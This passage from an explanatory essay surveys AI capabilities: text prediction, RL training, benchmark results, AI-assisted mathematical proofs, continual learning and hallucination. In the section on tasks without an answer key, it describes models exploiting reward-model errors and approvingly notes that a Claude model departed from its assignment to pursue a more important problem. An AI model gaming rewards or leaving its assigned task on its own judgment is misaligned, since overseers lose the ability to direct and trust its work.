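If the correlations come from overlapping processes, the blocks have parts in common, so improving or impairing the control of attention would affect several of them. The number of solved blocks would then be a poor measure of how much work remains. If the abilities were independent, the picture of blocks would be accurate, but success with language or mathematics would be no reason to expect success with memory or movement. None of these possibilities would fundamentally prevent a machine from having the abilities,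 because they concern only how the abilities are related.

A strong general factor in AI benchmarks is also no evidence about abilities that every model lacks. If every model in a study scored zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on long-term memory storage, that test would not correlate with any other, and the general factor among the remaining tests would be just as strong.

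## Knowledge, language and reasoning

Most lists of the mind's components separate knowledge, language and reasoning, and for decades researchers built a different kind of program for each. Large language models acquire all three from much the same training. They first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning later rewards good answers, and it works especially well on problems where a computer can check the result.

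### Predicting text

During pretraining, the model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss for that token is 0.69 if the model gave it a 50% chance and 4.6 if the model gave it a 1% chance, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

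A model needs different abilities to predict different texts. Continuing "the keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is" requires grammar. Completing "Canberra is the capital of" requires knowing a fact, and completing "Ann had twelve eggs and used five, which left" requires subtraction. Nobody labels these as different exercises, and the model has to use the same weights for all of them. It learns knowledge and language together because ordinary sentences mix them.

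Earlier projects handled knowledge, language and reasoning separately. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, whose staff spent decades writing common sense by hand as millions of logical statements. Other researchers built separate programs to analyse grammar, work out what pronouns refer to, or translate. Radford and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, found that GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the text of web pages, could answer questions, summarise articles and translate some French into English. It could translate some French even though the researchers had tried to remove non-English pages and had left only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 did most of these tasks poorly compared with specialised programs.

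Its successor, GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many weights. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed it a few solved examples and then a new problem. It added two-digit numbers correctly almost every time and three-digit numbers 80% of the time, but five-digit numbers only 9% of the time. A person who understands carrying can add numbers of any length, so GPT-3 had learned part of arithmetic without a reliable general method.

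### Rewarding right answers

Part of the trouble was that a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A long sum takes many steps in order, and a model that has to answer immediately may not have enough computation to complete them. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and a place to keep partial results. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM model a few examples with the working written out. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57% with no further training.

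Reinforcement learning makes this kind of working much better. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained one method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model tries the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

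Suppose that one attempt out of four is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem because the rewards are all the same. The model therefore has to train on problems that it can solve only sometimes.

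DeepSeek applied this to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers became much longer and began to include checks and new attempts after mistakes, though nobody had programmed the model to do either.

More computation at the time of answering also helps. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the o1 model solved 74% of the problems in the same competition with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%.

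Researchers disagree about how much of this reasoning is new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compares pretrained models with the same models after reinforcement learning. Given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the pretrained models solved more. The paper concludes that the rewards mostly increase how often models produce good lines of reasoning that pretraining had already made possible. If so, predicting text deserves even more of the credit for reasoning. But finding a good line of reasoning on the first attempt instead of the two-hundredth is a large part of what people mean by reasoning well.

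Training models to predict text gave them some ability in grammar, factual knowledge, translation and arithmetic, without researchers solving each problem separately. This fits poorly with the picture of the mind as a set of blocks, but it favors the argument's conclusion, because there may be fewer problems left than a list of components suggests. But these successes all came from one method, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If lasting memory or physical skill needs a different method, we can infer little about how soon anyone will find it from the number of abilities that came from predicting text.

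### Passing for a person

In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Their interrogators, students and people recruited online, exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and then decided which was the person.

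Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when researchers had instructed it to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and 36% of the time without that role. They chose ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements into questions, 23% of the time.

If interrogators could not tell the difference, the program would win 50% of the time. A score of 73% means that they found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the actual people, so their idea of how a person chats must have been partly wrong. The effect of the role also shows that the test was largely about style. Turing had worried that a machine would have to hide its arithmetic to pass, and the instructions had GPT-4.5 do something similar. The result is strong evidence that machines can handle everyday conversation, but much weaker evidence about reasoning, because the test was five minutes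 of mostly small talk. It also hardly involved memory.

### What other people believe

Conversation also depends on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. In a classic test, a girl puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will predict that the girl will look for it in the basket.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on a range of theory of mind tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse than people at recognising when someone had said something tactless by accident, apparently because it avoided committing to a conclusion about what the speaker knew. When the researchers asked which explanation was more likely, it usually chose the right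 one.

Models may have read many versions of the famous tests, so researchers have designed less familiar ones. Gu and colleagues (2024) built *SimpleToM* from very short everyday stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mouldy crisps, and a shopper takes it to the till. GPT-4o could nearly always tell that the shopper did not know about the mould. But it correctly predicted what people in such stories would do next only 49.5% of the time, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable only 15.3% of the time. When the researchers reminded it of its own answer about what the person knew and told it to use that answer in its reasoning, the scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7%. GPT-4o could infer what a person knew but often failed to use that inference without prompting, a small example of how a system can have the components of an ability without combining them.

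The Decrypto benchmark, which Lupu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a game instead of stories. A player gives hints about secret words, and the hints must make sense to a teammate but not to an eavesdropper. Models played worse than people. On the parts modelled on psychologists' experiments, the reasoning models of the time did worse than some older models, so training on mathematics and code had not automatically improved this ability. All these studies tested models that are now at least a year old, so the gaps may have shrunk since.

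### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* because leading models were scoring over 90% on popular tests of knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover mathematics, the sciences and the humanities and have short answers that a computer can grade. The best score in the original paper was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% when using tools.

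The early scores were low partly because the organisers rejected questions that the models of the time could answer. The later score reflects the tools as well as the model. Some of the official answers are probably wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, examined the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The organisers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026.

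Even so, the improvement is very large, and no person could do nearly as well across so many subjects. Machines are well above human level in this part of the cognitive profile. Phan and colleagues warned from the start that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions but not, by itself, an ability to do research.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

A model could do well on exams because it has read so much. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that require very little knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply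 it to a new grid, getting every square right.

| Version | What is different | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles with a hidden rule | GPT-4o: about 5% | OpenAI's o3, December 2024: 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Several rules at once, or rules that depend on context | o3: about 3% | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026: 84.6% |
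| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Small games with no instructions or stated goal | Leading models: below 1% | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 2026: 62.7%, or 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning between requests |

For the second version, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. In the third, the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people.

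The first version of the puzzles lasted five years, the second less than one, and the third only months. This is probably the best evidence that models can handle unfamiliar problems, because memorised facts are of little use in solving the puzzles. The evidence is imperfect, though, because OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in o3's training, and developers can generate thousands more of the same type. A program can also check every solution, which makes the puzzles very well suited to reinforcement learning.

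### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that primes become rarer among larger numbers but appear irregularly. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected their pattern to the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … . He extended this function to complex numbers and conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. If he was right, the usual formula for the number of primes below x is off by little more than √x, which is about a million when x is a trillion.

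In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model found a partial result about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, the result was an unintended by-product of a request to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude wrote the paper, two of the company's mathematicians examined it, and another employee worked with Claude to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

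Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

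Alpöge chose the problem and much of the strategy. He wanted to adapt an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a related problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers, and he led the work to a setting where two newer ideas might combine. Claude then worked out how to make the central step work for whole numbers. It also did most of the technical work in areas that Alpöge did not know well, and he released the proof before he had mastered all of it.

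Other people have only started to understand the argument. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. Its second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved statements. Proofs usually convince mathematicians by showing them why a theorem is true, but this theorem was established before the explanation was ready.

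Other results needed less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In September, a large group of OpenAI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agents took about 88 hours and sent each other 2.7 million messages.

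### Faster than anyone thought possible

AI also overturned some widely held beliefs about the limits of computers. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as 2, 5 and −7 do. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers and about n³ steps for a network of n points. Decades of work had produced only tiny improvements, so many computer scientists assumed that nobody could reduce either exponent and used this to argue that many other problems were also hard.

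In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions. They reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For 3SUM on a list of a million numbers, this saves only about 1% of the steps, and the extra work in the new method would outweigh that. But the assumptions ruled out any reduction in the exponent, so even a tiny one refutes them.

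Researchers already knew how to convert both problems into multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) when only some entries of the result matter. Standard fast methods compute every entry. The new algorithm starts with Don Coppersmith's 1982 method and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and the model went on to find a fast algorithm for the problem on which their security depended. The model produced 16 million tokens in that session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the proof, replaced parts of it with known results, removed its reliance on randomness and found further uses for the algorithm. Claude checked the main results in Lean.

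Vassilevska Williams had come close earlier. She and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had tried the same approach with other matrix methods but put their notes aside in 2023. After seeing Claude's proof, she gave the notes and two published papers to two publicly available Claude models. Each found the crucial algorithm after two prompts, in roughly an hour. Without the notes, neither completed the first stage in three attempts. The internal model, however, had found the approach without the notes.

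Later in October, AI refuted an even better-known assumption. A 3-SAT problem asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. The exponential time hypothesis stated that the number of steps needed to solve it must grow like 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how OpenAI proved this false. Anthropic published its own proof, found by a Claude model, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The new algorithms are still far too slow for large problems, so they don't overturn the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

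These results also bear on arguments that humanlike AI is impossible. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), from the same blog, includes a draft written two years earlier. One reason the draft gave for believing that 3SUM could not be solved faster was that many people had tried. It acknowledged that this was not mathematical evidence and said a theorem supporting the belief would be welcome. Many claims about what machines will never do have had the same kind of support, which turned out to be weak even for 3SUM, an exactly defined problem that experts had studied for decades.

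### Do the fallen limits predict the rest?

People often conclude from this record that machines will probably overcome their remaining limits too, since they now hold conversations, solve unfamiliar puzzles and prove deep theorems, all of which critics said they would never do.

The conclusion has some force because several of the predictions were specific and made in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had for decades named the Riemann Hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. One week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. When experts keep underestimating a technology, people have good reason to be more skeptical of the next confident claim that it will never do something.

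Supporters also complain that once a machine passes a test, critics say the test never measured intelligence and propose a harder one. Turing's onion illustrates this habit, which makes a claim about machines impossible to refute. But critics are sometimes right to change the test. Many people once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could beat a chess champion, and chess programs showed that they were wrong. A critic can fairly say that the Turing test doesn't require general intelligence either, after seeing how much depended on slang. The fair procedure is to say beforehand what a result would show, as Phan and colleagues did.

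A simple formula shows what the inference assumes. Laplace's rule of succession says that if s out of n similar cases turned out one way, and there is no other information, the chance that the next case will do the same is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If machines have overcome ten out of ten supposed limits, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that they will overcome the next. But the rule treats the cases as random draws from the same collection, and these were not. Nearly all involved tasks with a clear test of success, which makes it possible both to train a model by reinforcement learning and to announce that a limit has been overcome. No clear test shows when a machine has acquired good judgement, so the record would contain few abilities like this even if machines were improving at them.

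### Tasks without an answer key

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check success, and open-ended ones, though they accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found evidence for such a gap in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes exponential progress on verifiable tasks and much weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times longer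 than the lengths OpenAI measured in its own work.

The training method helps to explain the gap. If no program can check an answer, developers can train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer and use its predictions as rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that as training continued, the predicted score kept rising, but the real quality of the answers rose for a while and then fell, because the model had learned to exploit errors in the predictions. A model trained to write proofs in Lean has far fewer errors to exploit, because a program checks each proof.

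There is also evidence that the gap can narrow. GPT-4.5 convinced human judges that it was human in conversation, where no program could have marked its replies. Claude found the 3SUM algorithm after departing from its assignment to pursue something more important, an ability people expect open-ended research to require. Developers can also divide a vague standard into smaller questions that are easier to judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained a model on checklists for medical answers, with items such as whether the reply mentions a particular danger. This worked better than giving each answer a single overall grade.

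The evidence for a gap is stronger for now, because METR tested current models directly on tasks that need judgement. It suggests that the problem is unsolved but gives no sign of a fundamental barrier. People have no answer key for such tasks either. A scientist may wait years to learn whether a research project was a good idea, and an editor may never find out whether a rejected book would have sold. They develop judgement from a few slow, unreliable results, which requires remembering what they tried and learning a lot from each case.

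## Lasting memory, learning from experience and knowing what one does not know

People who start a new job are often of little use for months, then improve by noticing what works. A language model does not improve this way. Developers normally stop changing its weights after training, so it starts its thousandth task with the same abilities as its first. During a conversation it can use anything in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but this does not change its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

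The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did much to make learning from experience the ability that people most often say machines lack. In a June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel described spending over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick clips, and rated the models five out of ten at this work. They sometimes became useful partway through a session, after Patel had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but by the next session they had lost what they learned. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, and argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

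The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the inability to learn on the job was probably not the main thing limiting models on most useful tasks. At the time, models failed at programming tasks that took a person three hours, usually because they got confused. Models now often finish tasks that take a person a day or more, so a lack of lasting memory explains a larger share of what they still cannot do.

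### How new learning erases old learning

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after training a small network on sums that involve 1 and then on sums that involve 2. The network lost its ability to do the first set of sums as it learned the second.

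A network with two weights shows why. Suppose it has to judge whether an animal can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. It adds one weight if the animal is a bird and another if the animal is light, and both weights start at zero.

1. It trains on a sparrow, a light bird that flies. Both weights contribute to the answer, so training raises them equally, to 0.5 each. The sparrow now scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is right.
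2. It trains on a penguin, a heavy bird that does not fly. Only the "bird" weight affects this answer, so training lowers that weight to 0. The penguin now scores 0, which is also right.
3. The sparrow now scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network has half forgotten it, although it saw nothing new about sparrows.

The network could have learned both facts, since a "bird" weight of 0 and a "light" weight of 1 would give the right answer for both animals. Training that alternated between them would gradually reach those values. Nothing in training on the penguin alone kept the answer for the sparrow correct. A large model has billions of weights, but each one also contributes to many answers.

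Alternating between old and new material is called rehearsal, and it works if the old material is available. For a large model, that material is trillions of words, so developers usually mix old and new data in occasional large training runs instead of updating the model after every conversation. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system that learns from feedback while in use, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger, so making models larger may not be enough to prevent it.

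Companies also have a reason besides forgetting to keep a model's weights fixed. They test the model and check it for dangerous behaviour before release, and they build other software around it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in released models is the loss of this certification, because every test result applies to one exact set of weights. Employers accept that people also change after the interview as they learn on the job.

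### Long contexts, stored notes and adapters

Engineers have three common ways to make up for the missing memory. The simplest is a longer context window. If a model could take in six months of work at once, it might not matter that its weights never changed.

Storage is one difficulty, because for each token in the context a model keeps a set of numbers that later tokens can refer to. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel's June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, gives the size of this record as 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. A million tokens therefore need 320 gigabytes, several times the memory of a typical AI chip. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so six months of watching a colleague work full time would need over 300,000 gigabytes. By comparison, training leaves only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token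 the model reads. Newer designs compress the record considerably, but models also tend to use very long contexts less reliably than short ones.

With retrieval, the system saves notes or documents outside the model, searches them when a question comes up, and copies the relevant passages into the context. This takes little compute and reproduces details such as an address or a client's preferences exactly. It fails when the search misses the right note, which is likely if the new situation resembles the old one but is described in different words. It also fails when nobody could have written the lesson down. When Patel's coding assistant replaced a long session with a summary, it would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

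An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones alone. The usual kind is called LoRA. If W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000, so the update is cheap to train and store. Small updates disturb old knowledge less, but they still disturb it. Keeping a separate adapter for every lesson avoids this, at the price of having to choose the right one each time and of lessons that cannot build on each other.

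### Do the substitutes hide a gap?

Hendrycks and colleagues, whose scheme gave GPT-5 zero for memory storage, call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to cover for a weak one. They argue that using long contexts as memory takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They also argue that searching documents hides the fact that the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting store of its own experience that it can update. They suggest an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights as a possible solution, so they do not object to every artificial memory.

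Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert expects that a model given every post from a newsletter, tagged by topic and number of readers, could already make useful suggestions. A person with a poor memory can also do most jobs well with an excellent filing system. On this view, the system needs to do better the next time, and where it stores the information is an engineering detail.

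Lambert is probably right about facts and records, for which a searchable file is often better than human memory. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games when software preserved its reasoning also shows how much a simple record can add. Skills are harder to supply this way. A model with good notes has a full record of its practice but improves only as much as rereading allows, whereas an amnesia patient can improve with practice without remembering it. A humanlike machine would need both to remember its practice and to improve from it.

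### Experiments with learning during use

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether a model could learn twenty facts, one after another. They invented the facts so that the model could not have read them before. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into a small open model, Qwen3-4B, before training on the next. To answer the test questions, the model had to do more than repeat the facts. For example, it had to work out whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

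When the training data repeated each fact in two fixed forms, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. When the data had 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings and consequences, it correctly answered 46%. The original model scored 91% with the fact in its prompt, though under more generous grading. Supplying facts as notes therefore still worked much better than training them into the weights.

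A follow-up experiment tested whether the varied examples made a fact stick or made the later training less destructive. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the two stages separately:

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

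The figures are the shares of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly. They depended almost entirely on the later training. This fits the sparrow example, where the damage came from how the network learned about the penguin. Some of what looks like erased memory may also be a failure to retrieve it. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it still typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a sentence stating that fact.

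Jessy Lin and colleagues had tried to limit the damage directly in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model has a large bank of memory slots and uses only a few for each token. To teach it a new fact, they changed only the slots that the model used heavily for that fact and rarely for other text. In the two-weight example, this would mean finding a weight that matters for penguins and hardly at all for sparrows. Ordinary training on new facts cut the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%, and LoRA cut it by 71%. The new method cut it by 11% and taught the new facts equally well.

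Models can also help write their own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model turn a passage into training notes, and rewarded it for notes that improved its later answers. After training on its notes, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. It still forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

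*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then biology. A standard measure of forgetting is

BWT = average over earlier tasks of (final score − score just after learning the task)

If a model scores 70% on finance after the finance stage and 50% at the end, finance contributes −20 points.

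One method repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Lessons stored as text can therefore be lost too, because a rewrite that helps with the new task may remove what helped with the old one. Only a form of self-distillation, in which training moves the new version of the model towards the previous version's answers, ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

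The same paper tested the methods on facts that change, using monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. The stability of self-distillation was a disadvantage here, because a method that protects old knowledge also protects outdated knowledge. Reinforcement learning adapted best, although it was sensitive to unreliable rewards. The paper calls the failure to replace an old belief "catastrophic memorizing". A person who moves house has to stop treating the old address as home but still remember having lived there, and no single setting for how fast weights change allows both.

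All of these models are small, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones. But they show that forgetting is a matter of degree and that the right method can greatly reduce it. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually, so the claim is partly promotional, but nobody has proved it wrong.

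Some commercial AI already learns during use. Cursor Tab, a feature that suggests edits to programmers, learns from which suggestions they accept. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, it handles over 400 million requests a day, and what it learns from them is the same for every user. In June 2026 Patel knew of no released model that updated its weights differently for each user. One person's sessions provide too little data for that. In late November Patel still described current models as lacking basic learning abilities.

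### How much data learning takes

Continual learning therefore depends on data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, also from June 2026, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, at 2,000 words an hour. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much.

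The BabyLM Challenge measures what models can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child hears. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words and add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organisers want to make training cheaper and to find out which parts of a child's situation make language easy to learn.

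A common BabyLM test shows a model two nearly identical sentences and checks whether it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, got about 86% of these right after training on 100 million words. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing scores 50%, it got only about 58%. So a network can learn much of English grammar from roughly the amount of language a child hears, but it learns far less about the things the words refer to, which a child also sees and handles.

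Even this comparison favors the models. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules allow ten passes through the data and unlimited computation, while a child hears each sentence once.

Patel's example for skills is driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training, Waymo's and Tesla's systems needed at least a thousand times as much data. Supporters of current methods have several explanations for such gaps.

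They argue, for instance, that evolution did for people what pretraining does for models. But the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel concludes that evolution supplied a good way of learning and that most of the content comes from experience. That still gives people a large advantage at birth, so the comparison shows a difference between whole systems more than a fault in one training algorithm.

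People see and hear far more than words, but the quantity of sights and sounds cannot explain their efficiency, because people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

A third explanation is size, because larger models learn more from each example and the brain has about 100 trillion connections. The effect has a limit. DeepMind researchers fitted a formula for the loss L in 2022, in a study known as Chinchilla:

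L = E + A/N⁰·³⁴ + B/D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term would disappear, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Closing a gap of 50,000 times or more would therefore take something other than larger models, at least if the formula holds that far beyond the models it came from.

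A machine might learn from little experience by practising in imagination. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, learned a model of each Atari game and used it to try out moves before making them. After two hours of real play, it would probably beat a person who had played for the same time. It used extra computation to make up for scarce experience, as people perhaps do when they mentally rehearse a conversation. This is much harder outside games, because the program first needs a good enough model of the world to practise in.

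### Why models state falsehoods confidently

A system that learns from experience also has to notice when it does not know something, so that it can ask or look it up. Language models are often bad at this. When asked about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, a model may describe one, although Napoleon never fought there. People usually call such errors hallucinations, but a better word is confabulation, psychologists' term for filling a gap in memory with something one invents but believes. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on the part of Hendrycks and colleagues' test that measures this.

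Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave two main reasons in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The first comes from pretraining. Some facts, such as the spelling of a common word, follow a pattern, while others, such as a stranger's birthday, are arbitrary. If a birthday appears only once in the training data, a model has little basis for telling the right date from 364 plausible alternatives. Kalai and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

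This explains errors but not why models make them instead of admitting ignorance. The second reason is that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing is then always the better strategy, and developers who train for high scores teach their models to guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline, while one that is 90% sure would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 and should answer.

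Such rules help only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and similarly for other levels. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

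| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points. A low calibration error does not make a model knowledgeable. A model that assigned 50% confidence to every answer and was right half the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

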